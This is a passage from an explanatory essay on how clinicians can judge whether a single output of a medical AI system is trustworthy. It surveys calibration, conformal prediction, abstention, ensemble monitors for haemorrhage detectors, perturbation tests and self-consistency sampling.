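Even if a group figure is precise and the choice of group is obvious, the output for a particular patient might still depend on an accident of training. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines "predictive multiplicity" as several models performing almost equally well but giving conflicting predictions. In its criminal justice example, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17% of the people in the data.

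Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured the effect in medicine. They trained 50 versions of a neural network for each combination of five image datasets (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays) and four network designs. The versions in each group of 50 differed only in the random numbers from which the network's last layer started. On the main statistical test, all but two of the 1,000 versions were indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. A second test, which compares two versions image by image, found many more differences. With one of the designs, only 12% of the other versions trained on abdominal scans were indistinguishable from the best on this test. But every group still contained other versions that were indistinguishable from its best.

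They then measured the share of images that received different diagnoses from different versions. It ranged from 1.2%, for one design on the blood cells, to 50% for another on the breast ultrasounds. The 50% overstates how often any two versions disagree, because an image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 versions disagreed with the others. The ultrasound test set also had only 156 images. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two such versions disagree about as often as each of them errs. With an average accuracy of 88.5%, that would be about one ultrasound in nine. For a woman whose scan is among them, whether the output is "malignant" depends on which version the manufacturer happened to ship.

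The unstable images were mostly ones that many versions got wrong, so disagreement between versions is a useful sign of a doubtful case. But agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, because the versions sometimes all made the same mistake on the chest X-rays. The buyer of a closed product receives only one version and cannot train fifty more, but may be able to test whether small changes to the image alter the output.

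Roth and Tolbert describe how model builders can remove any large and widespread disagreement between two models. Suppose the models predict which patients will return to hospital within twelve weeks, and for a certain thousand patients one gives an average risk of 60% and the other 20%. If the hospital then finds that half of the thousand return, the second model was badly wrong about them, and its builders can correct it for patients of that kind. They can repeat this step until no such disagreement remains. Roth and Tolbert accept that the method doesn't settle the probability for a single patient, which is what the clinician wants to know.

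### A better reason of the same kind

Narrower figures partly correct one of the two asymmetries that Herrmann and colleagues describe, which is that the clinician cannot put the system's success rate in context. A radiologist who reads the pneumothorax results learns that when the system reports a collapsed lung, it is right in 90% of images with a drain and 60% of those without. She can see whether the image shows a drain and adjust her trust accordingly. If this patient has no drain, the 60% figure is far more useful to her than the overall rate.

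The 60% is still evidence only about how reliable the system is. To find the pneumothorax herself, she would look for the thin line that marks the edge of the lung, and she can't learn from the figure where that line is or whether it is there. If she sees no line and the system still reports a pneumothorax, the figure doesn't help her work out why they disagree.

Membership of a group can itself be first-order evidence. If a disease is more common in older people, a patient's age bears directly on whether he has it. But the clinician already knows his age without the AI. If she has raised her estimate because of it, and then raises it again using the share of positive outputs that are correct among older patients, she counts the same evidence twice, because that share already reflects how common the disease is among them.

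## Can the system's own confidence flag a doubtful case?

A group figure, such as the 60% for X-rays without a chest drain, is the same for every patient in the group. Many systems also attach a confidence score to each output, such as "melanoma, 0.93", computed from the individual patient's photograph. If the dermatologist could rely on that score, she could use a low one to spot a doubtful output without having to decide which past patients resemble this one.

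### Where the number comes from

A neural network that sorts photographs into diagnoses first calculates a raw number for each diagnosis on its list. A final step called softmax turns these into positive scores that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the total. If the raw numbers are 2.2 for melanoma and 0 for benign, *e*^2.2 is about 9 and *e*^0 is 1, so the melanoma score is about 9/10, or 0.90.

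This calculation does not ensure that the score is the probability of melanoma, even though it looks like one. Suppose a second network always produces raw numbers twice as large as the first network's. Doubling doesn't change which of a patient's two numbers is larger, so both networks give every patient the same diagnosis and have the same success rate. But the second network gives this photograph a different melanoma score, 0.99. At most one of the two scores can match how often such lesions really are melanomas.

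Softmax also makes the scores for the listed diagnoses add up to 1, whatever the photograph shows. A skin-cancer system given a picture of a coffee cup still returns scores for "melanoma" and "benign". A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know."

### Calibration

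A system is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, of the lesions a calibrated system scores 0.8 for melanoma, 80% are melanomas. If *Y* is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest, and *f*(*X*) is the score computed from a patient's data *X*, then the average of *Y* among patients with *f*(*X*) = *v* is *v*, for every score *v*.

In the invented test, 80 of the 110 lesions labelled "melanoma" were melanomas, or 73%. Calibrated scores would be more informative than that single figure. Suppose 50 of the 110 lesions had a score of 0.96, and 48 of them were melanomas, while the other 60 had a score of about 0.53, and 32 of them were melanomas. The dermatologist would then have good reason to treat high-scoring and low-scoring "melanoma" labels differently.

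The difference also matters when she weighs the output against her own findings. The pigment that came away under her blade lowered the probability of melanoma from 73% to below 3%. A score of 0.96 means odds of 24 to 1. On the same assumptions as before, the pigment finding divides those odds by 100, to 0.24 to 1. The probability is then 19%, which is too high for her to send that patient home.

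Calibration alone is a modest requirement, though. In the invented test, 100 of the 1,000 lesions were melanomas, so a program that gave every lesion a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated. It would also be useless, because its scores would not distinguish one lesion from another. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) treats calibration as one desirable property among others, because calibration does not guarantee that predictions have small errors.

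Checking calibration is harder when doctors act on the scores. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients a 0.8 risk of stroke, and doctors treat them all and prevent half of the strokes. Only 40 patients have a stroke, so the scores look twice as high as they should be. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes this problem and proposes estimating what would have happened without treatment. The problem is different for a program that detects melanoma, because treatment cannot change whether a lesion was already a melanoma when the dermatologist photographed it. But if doctors take tissue samples mainly from lesions with high scores, the hospital learns little about whether the low scores were right.

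### Calibration within many groups

A score that is right on average can still be wrong for every group. Suppose half of the lesions scored 0.8 are on the feet, and 65% of these are melanomas, compared with 95% of the rest. The average is 80%, as calibration requires, but the score is 15 percentage points off in both groups. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring the scores to match the observed frequencies within each of many groups, which may overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

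Multicalibration partly helps with the reference class problem. The 68-year-old patient with a spot on the heel belongs to both the over-60 group and the group with foot lesions, and the system's success rate differed between the two. If the system is multicalibrated, a score of 0.8 is right on average in each group, among the lesions given that score, so the dermatologist does not have to choose between the groups. The score could still be wrong on average for foot lesions in patients over 60, unless the developers included that combination in their list of groups.

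In practice, the list of groups checked for calibration is often short. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests a fixed set of groups defined by recorded attributes and describes this as common in practical experiments. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that multicalibration may overlook any group that nobody chose. Patients with an untreated collapsed lung would have been such a group, since the test data did not record who had a chest drain. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* concludes that calibration is always relative to a class of tests.

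A hospital that buys a closed product may also struggle to check a claim that it is multicalibrated. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* reports that estimating how far a given system is from being multicalibrated can take more computation than building one that is.

### Systems that "know when they don't know"

Grote (2021), in *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, responds to Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, who hold that doctors can be justified in trusting a system whose workings they cannot see. For Grote, the central difficulty is how a physician can know whether to trust a particular output. Inexperienced physicians who cannot tell come to rely on the system too much and accept its mistakes. But doctors and developers can have higher-order evidence even about an opaque system, and Grote looks for it in uncertainty quantification,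 which estimates how uncertain an output is.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) explains why a system's good record is not enough. He compares its overall performance with the average effect of a drug in a trial, which does not determine the best treatment for an individual patient. He adds that a drug's average effect often carries over to new patients better than a system's performance does, because just moving the system to another hospital in the same city can make it fail.

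Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says*, warn against treating AI systems as partners with virtues of their own, but they want outputs to show uncertainty and to mark where the system lacks relevant information, such as the patient's experience. They add that when the evidence is very strong, an overly cautious output can mislead as badly as an overconfident one.

Grote's demand is reasonable. A system that met it would give the dermatologist a reason to trust or doubt its output for the particular heel she is examining, though she still would not know what the system had detected in the photograph. The demand also leaves open how a system can produce a trustworthy warning, since softmax scores may not be reliable.

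### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction offers a partial answer. It replaces the single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, for numerical outcomes. For diagnoses, it works like this:

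1. Choose the share of errors to tolerate, called α. With α = 0.1, the set should contain the true diagnosis in at least 90% of cases.
2. Take *n* labelled cases that the developers did not use to train the system. For each, calculate how badly the model fits the true diagnosis. A simple measure of this misfit is 1 minus the score the model gave the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the *n* misfits from smallest to largest and take the one ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, the 90th smallest. It serves as the threshold.
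4. For a new patient, calculate the misfit of every diagnosis on the list and return each one that does not exceed the threshold.

If the 90th smallest misfit is 0.65, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.35. A lesion scored 0.50 for ordinary mole, 0.40 for melanoma and 0.10 for wart gets the set "mole or melanoma". A lesion scored 0.90 for mole gets "mole" alone. If no diagnosis reaches 0.35, the set is empty.

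If the new patient and the 99 labelled cases come from the same population, the misfit of her true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among them. Her true diagnosis is in the set if that rank is 90th or better, which has a probability of 90%. This proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to a black box and even to a bad model, though a bad model will tend to return larger sets.

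The method needs enough labelled cases. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the formula gives the ninth smallest of eight misfits, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return every diagnosis.

It also assumes that the new and the labelled cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases was equally likely. A new camera can break this assumption, and so can a change in how common each disease is. The change in disease frequency is easier to overlook because each photograph may look ordinary on its own.

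### A guarantee for the average patient

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, but for only 70% of the rest, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though one patient in five belongs to a group with a 30% error rate, three times the tolerated 10%.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give a similar hypothetical example from dermatology, with 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for the 5% of patients who are black. (Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true diagnosis.) In their test on seven skin conditions, the overall guarantee held, but coverage was higher than promised for ordinary moles and lower for melanomas, which are more dangerous to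 miss. On a set of pneumonia images, *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* found coverage of exactly 90% overall, but 84% in one class and 92% in the other.

Developers can set a separate threshold for each group. According to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), Lu and colleagues did this for skin images and maintained coverage across demographic groups. But each threshold needs its own labelled cases, and Mehrtens and colleagues point out that these are hard to collect for rare diseases and combinations of attributes.

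Barber and colleagues explain why no method can usefully offer the stronger guarantee of 90% for every individual patient without further assumptions. In their example, a doctor predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. With enough precise measurements, the patient matches no past patient exactly. Unless the doctor assumes that similar patients respond similarly, her response might differ sharply from those of all similar patients, and no amount of data about other people can rule this out. Earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman show that a method guaranteeing coverage for practically every possible patient would need intervals of infinite average length.

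Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population rather than for each patient. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. If the method failed for more than 5% of patients in any such group, those failures alone would exceed 0.5% of the whole population. This approach produces very wide intervals, and Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can make them narrower while protecting every possible group.

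The solution is to adapt split conformal prediction so that its guarantee covers fewer groups, for example only groups of patients who are close to each other by some chosen measure. Somebody then has to decide what counts as close, which is the reference class problem again.

### Tests on new patients and new hospitals

In most recent tests on medical data, coverage is close to its target on cases from the original source but can fall far below it on cases from other sources.

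Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others. Coverage met its target at the original clinics but fell short at the new ones. It also fell short when they kept the original images and changed only the proportion that contained tumours. Setting a new threshold with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage.

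Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, tested systems that sort photographs of the retina into five grades of diabetic eye disease. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible grades for each photograph, meant to include the true grade at a chosen target rate. They used 2,930 photographs from an Indian eye hospital for training and 366 others to set the threshold for including a grade. On further photographs from the same collection, the sets included the true grade about as often as intended. On 1,744 photographs from another collection, Messidor-2, the sets from a standard conformal method included the true grade in 63% of cases when the target was 90%, and in 71% when it was 95%.

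They also tried a method that returns only unbroken ranges of grades, such as "moderate to severe". On a third collection, with a 95% target, this raised coverage of severe disease from 75% to 94.5% for one network. But the average range contained about three of the five grades, so the doctor often still had to choose among several.

The worst result comes from *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models for chronic kidney disease. Coverage, which had a target of 90%, was 97% on the original data but between 22% and 25% on records from another source. Two of the models still returned a single diagnosis for at least 99% of the new patients, and about three quarters of those apparently certain answers were wrong. The study proposes treating such a drop in coverage as a warning that the model is outside its valid domain.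 Detecting the drop requires patients whose true diagnoses are already known, so the warning can protect only later patients.

Local labelled cases also helped in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*. The researchers set a new threshold with 1,000 outside images and tested it on 1,000 more. Coverage was 90.2% for a 90% target and 94.6% for a 95% target. A hospital can do the same with a closed product if the product shows its scores, not just a diagnosis.

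A small change in the patients may be harder to notice. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) mixed tissue images so that 90% came from the original hospital and 10% from another. Every method still reached 90% coverage overall, so a hospital that monitored only that figure would not have seen that some methods' coverage was less even across more and less reliable predictions.

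Coverage can also make a set look more useful than it is. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal sets with the labels that four experts gave to 438 image tiles from cervical smears taken in rural Kenya. The sets, produced by three conformal methods on each of three networks, often contained the true class together with classes that no expert had chosen, and they did not match the experts' disagreements well. A doctor who reads the set as a list of diagnoses worth considering may therefore pursue some that her colleagues would dismiss.

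These methods are harder to apply to language models, which write text one fragment at a time. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and because it can word the same diagnosis in several ways, the probability of that diagnosis is split among the wordings. The model generates a phrase such as "95% sure" the same way as the rest of its answer, and a hospital would have to compare that figure with outcomes like any other score. The four steps above apply directly if the model has to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses.

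### Abstaining and deferring

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) argues that estimating the uncertainty of individual predictions would let medical systems abstain automatically. Under the simplest rule, every case below a minimum confidence score goes to a clinician.

Mehrtens and colleagues show that conformal sets with a single diagnosis can be wrong far more often than the guarantee suggests, so it is a mistake to accept cases on that basis. For example, with 100 patients, a yes-or-no diagnosis and a 90% guarantee, one system might return 80 correct single answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 sets containing both answers. Another might return both answers for 90 patients and a wrong single answer for the other 10. Both achieve 90% coverage, but the first system is right in 89% of its single answers and the second in none.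 The researchers recommend choosing the minimum confidence score directly, so that accuracy among the cases above it reaches a stated level with high probability. This also needs many labelled cases that resemble the new ones.

A case that the system is unsure about may be even harder for the clinician, so low confidence is not always a good reason to hand it over. "Learning to defer" methods therefore also account for how well the clinician is likely to do. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added uncertainty estimates to such a method and tested it on diagnosing fluid around the lungs. The new method referred 36% of patients to a clinician, compared with 69% for the earlier method, and both had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive outputs that are correct.

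CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues presented in 2023, is an early medical example. It uses an existing tool's confidence scores to combine the tool's strengths with those of radiologists. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a related idea to liver scarring. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

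More recent proposals go beyond simply refusing to answer. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) reports on an MIT framework that flags predictions whose stated certainty exceeds the supporting evidence, then suggests particular tests or a specialist to consult.

When a system abstains, the dermatologist has to rely on her own evidence. She has lost nothing if she had already formed her own view, and she may decide to take more time over the case. But the abstention doesn't help her tell whether the spot is malignant or benign.

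### Confident errors

All these methods are worst at catching high-confidence errors, because the same calculation produces both the score and the diagnosis. Grote describes systems for detecting Covid-19 that relied on text in the margins of chest X-rays, the edges of the images or the position of the patient's shoulders. If text in the margin pushes the output towards "Covid-19", it also raises the confidence score.

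Conformal prediction can fail to flag an image unlike anything in the training data. Hagos and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated points from three classes. Points near a boundary between classes get larger prediction sets, as they should, while points far from a boundary usually get small ones. But an unfamiliar image can also land far from every boundary, and the system then returns a wrong diagnosis with a high score. In the team's tests on cervical smears, the sets were better at capturing ambiguity than at detecting unfamiliar images. This is a concern because a doctor can often see that an image is ambiguous but may have no way to tell that it is unfamiliar to the system.

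Even a perfectly calibrated system makes some confident errors. If it gives 1,000 lesions a melanoma score of 0.01, about ten of them will be melanomas. A rule that sends every lesion scored between 0.05 and 0.95 to a dermatologist would miss all of these. The hospital would know to expect about ten misses, but after a change of camera or patients it could no longer rely on that estimate, as the results for kidney disease show.

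The dermatologist should take a melanoma score of 0.97 for the spot on the heel more seriously than a score of 0.55 if her hospital has found that the scores are calibrated on its own patients. Otherwise, the same error may have produced both the diagnosis and the high score. To find out, she needs information that did not go into the score, such as the fact that pigment came away under her blade.

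## Can an independent check test each output of a closed product?

A hospital that buys a closed product can still check each output, for example by running a second program on the same scan and comparing the results, or by resubmitting the scan with a trivial change to see whether the output stays the same. Neither check requires access to the product's settings or training data, and both work even if the product returns a single word with no score.

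According to Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, most buyers lack the means to measure a product's overall performance and rely on the vendor to do it. When others do monitor a product, they usually review past cases. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, used 332,809 head CT scans from 37 US radiology practices to study whether ChatGPT could help monitor a commercial program that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Such work can give a hospital a better estimate of a product's success rate, but a radiologist reading a scan needs to know whether the output for that scan is right.

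### Five more models for the same scan

Researchers at Stanford designed the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) for this purpose. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested it on a bleeding detector that the US regulator, the FDA, had cleared for sale. It works like this:

1. The detector processes a head CT and returns "bleed" or "no bleed".
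2. Five neural networks of different designs, which the researchers trained separately for the same task, each process the same scan and return their own answers.
3. A program counts how many of the five match the detector's answer.
4. Depending on that count, the radiologist receives a label of "increased", "similar" or "decreased" confidence, compared with the detector's usual accuracy.

Fang and colleagues trained the five networks on 18,370 scans from a public collection. They set the thresholds with advice from radiologists, after looking at the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement.

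| Detector's output | Increased | Similar | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleed" | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| "No bleed" | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | none agree |

If an output has decreased confidence, the radiologist should set it aside and examine the scan as usual. The thresholds are asymmetric, though, so a "no bleed" output from the detector is labeled "similar" even when four of the five networks return "bleed". A stricter rule would catch more missed bleeds but flag more correct outputs, because most scans in ordinary practice show no bleed.

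The test set consisted of 2,919 scans from the researchers' own institution, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. From the published counts, the detector missed 532 of these bleeds and wrongly reported a bleed in 60 other scans. Agreement among the networks was a useful guide to when it was right:

| Detector's output | All five agreed | Detector right | Fewer than five agreed | Detector right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
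| "Bleed" | 653 | 97% | 190 | 79% |
| "No bleed" | 964 | 88% | 1,112 | 63% |

Bleeds were unusually common in this test. If only 15% of patients had one, about 7% of all "no bleed" outputs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of those on which all five networks agreed. The networks usually all agreed on scans with an obvious bleed or a clearly normal brain. They tended to disagree on faint bleeds and on things that resemble blood on a CT, such as calcium deposits or tumours.

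### Measured and simulated benefits

The figures above come from real outputs and known diagnoses, but Fang and colleagues calculated the benefits to patients and radiologists by assuming that a radiologist reviews every output with decreased confidence and always corrects the wrong ones. They also resampled the test scans to imitate settings where bleeds are more or less common. The gains below are relative to the detector's accuracy on its own, and false alarms are flagged outputs that were correct.

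| Patients with a bleed | Gain for "bleed" outputs | False alarms | Gain for "no bleed" outputs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% relative gain looks large partly because it starts from a low base. When only 5% of patients have a bleed, about 46% of this detector's "bleed" outputs would be right, and the gain raises that to about 63%. The gains are much smaller for "no bleed" outputs, which include the missed bleeds. When 15% of patients have a bleed, the flags remove only about a fifth of the errors among "no bleed" outputs.

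Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on "no bleed" outputs are clearly worthwhile only at the highest of the three rates. That conclusion depends on how one weighs false alarms against the missed bleeds that the monitor catches. At the 5% rate, the monitor raises three or four false alarms for each missed bleed it catches. A hospital might well accept those unnecessary second looks, since a missed bleed can be fatal. But radiologists may start to ignore a monitor whose flags are usually wrong.

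It is also unclear which departments would benefit. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* says the net gain for scans without a bleed is in emergency departments. But Fang and colleagues' methods section reports bleeds in 6.5% of their institution's emergency scans and 35% of its in-patient scans, which would put the gain on the wards instead.

EMM attached the label "increased" to more than half of the cases. Stanford Medicine reports this as an increase in clinicians' confidence, but Fang and colleagues did not measure anyone's confidence. They also did not test whether radiologists who received such labels made fewer mistakes or worked faster. The assumption that a radiologist always corrects a flagged error is optimistic, because the flagged scans include many of the faint bleeds that people miss.

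### Errors that the monitor shares

The monitor gave its highest confidence label to 138 of the detector's 592 errors (23%), because all five of its networks agreed with the detector. Of these 138 errors, 117 were missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues describe them as a small share of cases, about 4%, but that is a share of all 2,919 outputs, most of which were correct.

Of the bleeds the detector missed, 22% were also missed by all five networks, which is far more than chance would produce. If each network missed four bleeds in ten, as the detector did, and missed them independently of the detector and of one another, all five would miss about 1% of those bleeds (0.4 to the fifth power). Separately built networks can still fail together if a bleed is so small that it barely shows on the scan. The detector and the networks may also have learned from the same examples, since Fang and colleagues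 do not know whether the manufacturer trained its detector on the public collection they used.

An invented example shows how much shared errors can matter. A device errs in 5% of cases, so among 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. A monitor flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 8% of the right ones. In the lower row, the monitor flags only 20% of the wrong outputs because it shares blind spots with the device, and everything else is the same.

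| Errors the monitor flags | Flagged outputs | Wrong among these | Unflagged outputs | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 106 | 30 (28%) | 894 | 20 (2.2%) |
| 20% | 86 | 10 (12%) | 914 | 40 (4.4%) |

In the upper row, a missing flag is useful because an unflagged output is less than half as likely to be wrong as the device's average output. In the lower row, the risk is 4.4%, close to the 5% before any check, so a missing flag gives a clinician almost no extra reassurance. The hospital would also have trouble telling the rows apart by the number of flags, since the monitor raises 86 instead of 106. To find out which row applies, the hospital has to check a sample of unflagged outputs against the true diagnoses.

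So the monitor needs its own track record, broken down by patient group. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief on the same monitor, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that its performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data. They also acknowledge that each new task requires labelled scans for training. In the 2025 study, the benefit of more training data began to level off only after about 10,000 scans, more than many hospitals could label themselves.

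Fang and colleagues suggest training future monitors on artificially generated difficult cases. This might help them detect faint bleeds, but no training can help them detect a bleed that left no trace on the scan. To catch that, the check has to use information from outside the image, as the dermatologist did when she used a blade on the heel.

### Scans unlike the earlier ones

Another way to catch errors is to measure how unusual the patient's image is. A developer can compare a new image with the system's training data and issue a warning if it is too different. The buyer of a closed product doesn't have those data and needs a substitute, such as the hospital's own past scans.

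The Stanford group has since used this idea to look for missed bleeds. Carey reports in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* that the researchers retrained an existing model that handles both images and text on CT scans and the radiologists' reports on them. The model converts each scan into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises it, and similar scans should receive similar lists. The researchers then computed a new scan's average distance from known true negatives, which are scans without a bleed that the commercial detector had correctly labelled "no bleed". They used cosine distance, which treats two lists as arrows and equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when the arrows point in the same direction. If the detector returns "no bleed" for a scan that lies far from the true negatives, it may have missed a bleed.

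On the test scans, the detector alone missed 206 of 567 bleeds, a sensitivity of 64%. Adding the distance measure raised sensitivity to 75%, or to 81% with a looser threshold, recovering roughly 60 to 100 of the missed bleeds. It also moderately increased false positives, and the detector's specificity was already only 83%.

The distance is hard to interpret for a single scan. A scan may be far from the true negatives because the patient is bleeding, in which case the measure is in effect a second diagnosis. It may also be far from them because the hospital has bought a new scanner. The distance is then a sign that the detector may be working on unfamiliar data, and the patient may be well. The radiologist can't distinguish these cases from the number alone. A very small bleed may also change the embedding so little that the scan remains close to the true negatives.

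### Changes that should make no difference

A perturbation test checks whether the output changes when the input is altered in ways that are irrelevant to the diagnosis. If the dermatologist rotates her photograph of the heel by a few degrees and the output changes from "melanoma" to "benign", the system's answer depends on something unrelated to the lesion.

Hospital records can encode the same clinical information in many ways. The same illness can appear under a broader or narrower code, and the same blood test in different units. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether re-encoding patients' data in clinically equivalent ways changed a model's outputs. It hardly ever did on the records of US diabetes patients. The model's instability score was 0.0004, far inside the limit for a pass. In the same dataset, they found a large gap in performance between demographic subgroups. They also found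 that up to 49% of decisions changed when they moved the cutoff above which the model flags a patient.

A model can therefore be very stable and still work badly for some patients. A program that labels every lesion benign, for example, never changes its answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed their test for use before a hospital adopts a system, but a clinician could apply the same idea to one output by resubmitting an altered version of that patient's data. A different answer would be a good reason to distrust the output, but an unchanged answer is weaker evidence in its favour. If the system's mistake comes from a feature that the alteration leaves intact, such as a ruler beside the mole, the system will repeat the mistake.

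### Asking a language model the same question again

A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. Someone without access to the model's internal probabilities can ask the question ten times and count how often each answer comes up.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, compared this method with ones that need less computation, using a small language model that Apple makes available to app developers. The model reported about 99% confidence almost regardless of whether it was right. On factual questions, that figure distinguished correct answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing (AUC 0.53), while agreement among five samples had an AUC of 0.75. When the researchers made the model abstain if its samples disagreed, confident invented answers fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy among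 the answers it did give rose from 43% to 83%. However, the user gets fewer answers, and each one takes several times as much computation.

Repetition only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, works out when it helps. Let *p* be the probability that a single answer is right and *K* the number of samples. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the most common answer is wrong is at most

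exp(−2*K*(*p* − ½)²).

With *p* = 0.8 and 25 samples, this is about 1%. But suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 30% of the time for a certain patient and the same wrong diagnosis 70% of the time. The wrong diagnosis then wins the vote in 84% of cases with five samples and in 98% with 25, so asking more often makes it look more certain. This is an extreme case of shared errors, because all the opinions come from one model.

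Neither study used patients' cases, so the figures may not carry over to diagnosis. In medicine, a different consistency check compares a written report with the image it describes. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) presents Rad-Linter, a language model that judges whether a chest X-ray report fits a score derived from the image. It classified 98.5% of report-score pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a set of fixed rules, which did especially badly when a report described a finding in uncertain terms. But the researchers generated the correct answers automatically, and they point out that 98.5% is not the rate at which Rad-Linter finds clinically confirmed errors. Even a perfect consistency checker would flag a correct report if the score were wrong, because the two would not match.

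### A reason about reliability for this patient

Herrmann and colleagues grant that a clinician could make a final decision more easily if she knew that a case was easy for her but very difficult for the AI. A good monitor gives her some of that knowledge.

In the earlier example, the system is right 95% of the time and the clinician 85%. If their errors are independent, the system is right in 77% of their disagreements. The monitor flags 60% of the system's errors and 8% of its correct outputs. If the clinician's errors are also independent of the flags, the system is right in 31% of the disagreements with a flag and 89% of those without one, so a flag gives the clinician a reason to prefer her own judgment. If shared blind spots reduce the share of errors flagged to 20%, the two figures become 57% and 79%, and the system is more likely to be right than the clinician even when its output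 is flagged.

The assumption about the clinician is probably too favourable, since scans on which the networks disagree are often hard for radiologists too. If she is right about only 70% of the flagged cases, then even with the better monitor she has close to an even chance of being right when she disagrees with the product on a flagged case. She should then ask a colleague or order another test.

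Herrmann and colleagues consider whether software could warn of unfamiliar or misleading inputs. They reply that such detection tools are far from perfect and may even lower the system's performance, so the physician must still decide whether the AI has made an error. The concern about performance applies less to an outside monitor, which leaves the product's own outputs unchanged. An imperfect monitor can also be useful. Even if it misses 40% of errors, a flag from it can still lower the chance that the system is right from 77% to 31%. But they are right that the physician has to decide, because nothing in an unflagged output shows whether it is one of the errors that the monitor and the product share.

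The flag also doesn't show her what on the scan indicates disease. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, a reason to doubt "no bleed" is a reason to suspect a bleed, so the flag is statistical evidence about the patient, but it doesn't show her any blood. The detector in the Stanford study marks the slices of the scan that it classes as suspicious, and a radiologist can examine those slices herself. If the detector has missed the bleed altogether, a flag gives her a reason to recheck the whole scan but doesn't indicate where to look.

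## Do heat maps and feature scores show why an output was given?

Many products include a heat map to show the radiologist where to look, which is a copy of the image with colour marking the areas that mattered most for the output. Programs that work from patient records can instead list a score for each entry, such as age or blood pressure. Both are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a further calculation produces them after the system has returned its output. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. If the dermatologist had a faithful explanation of why the system classified the spot on the heel as melanoma, she could start comparing the reasons in it with her own.

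### How a gradient heat map works

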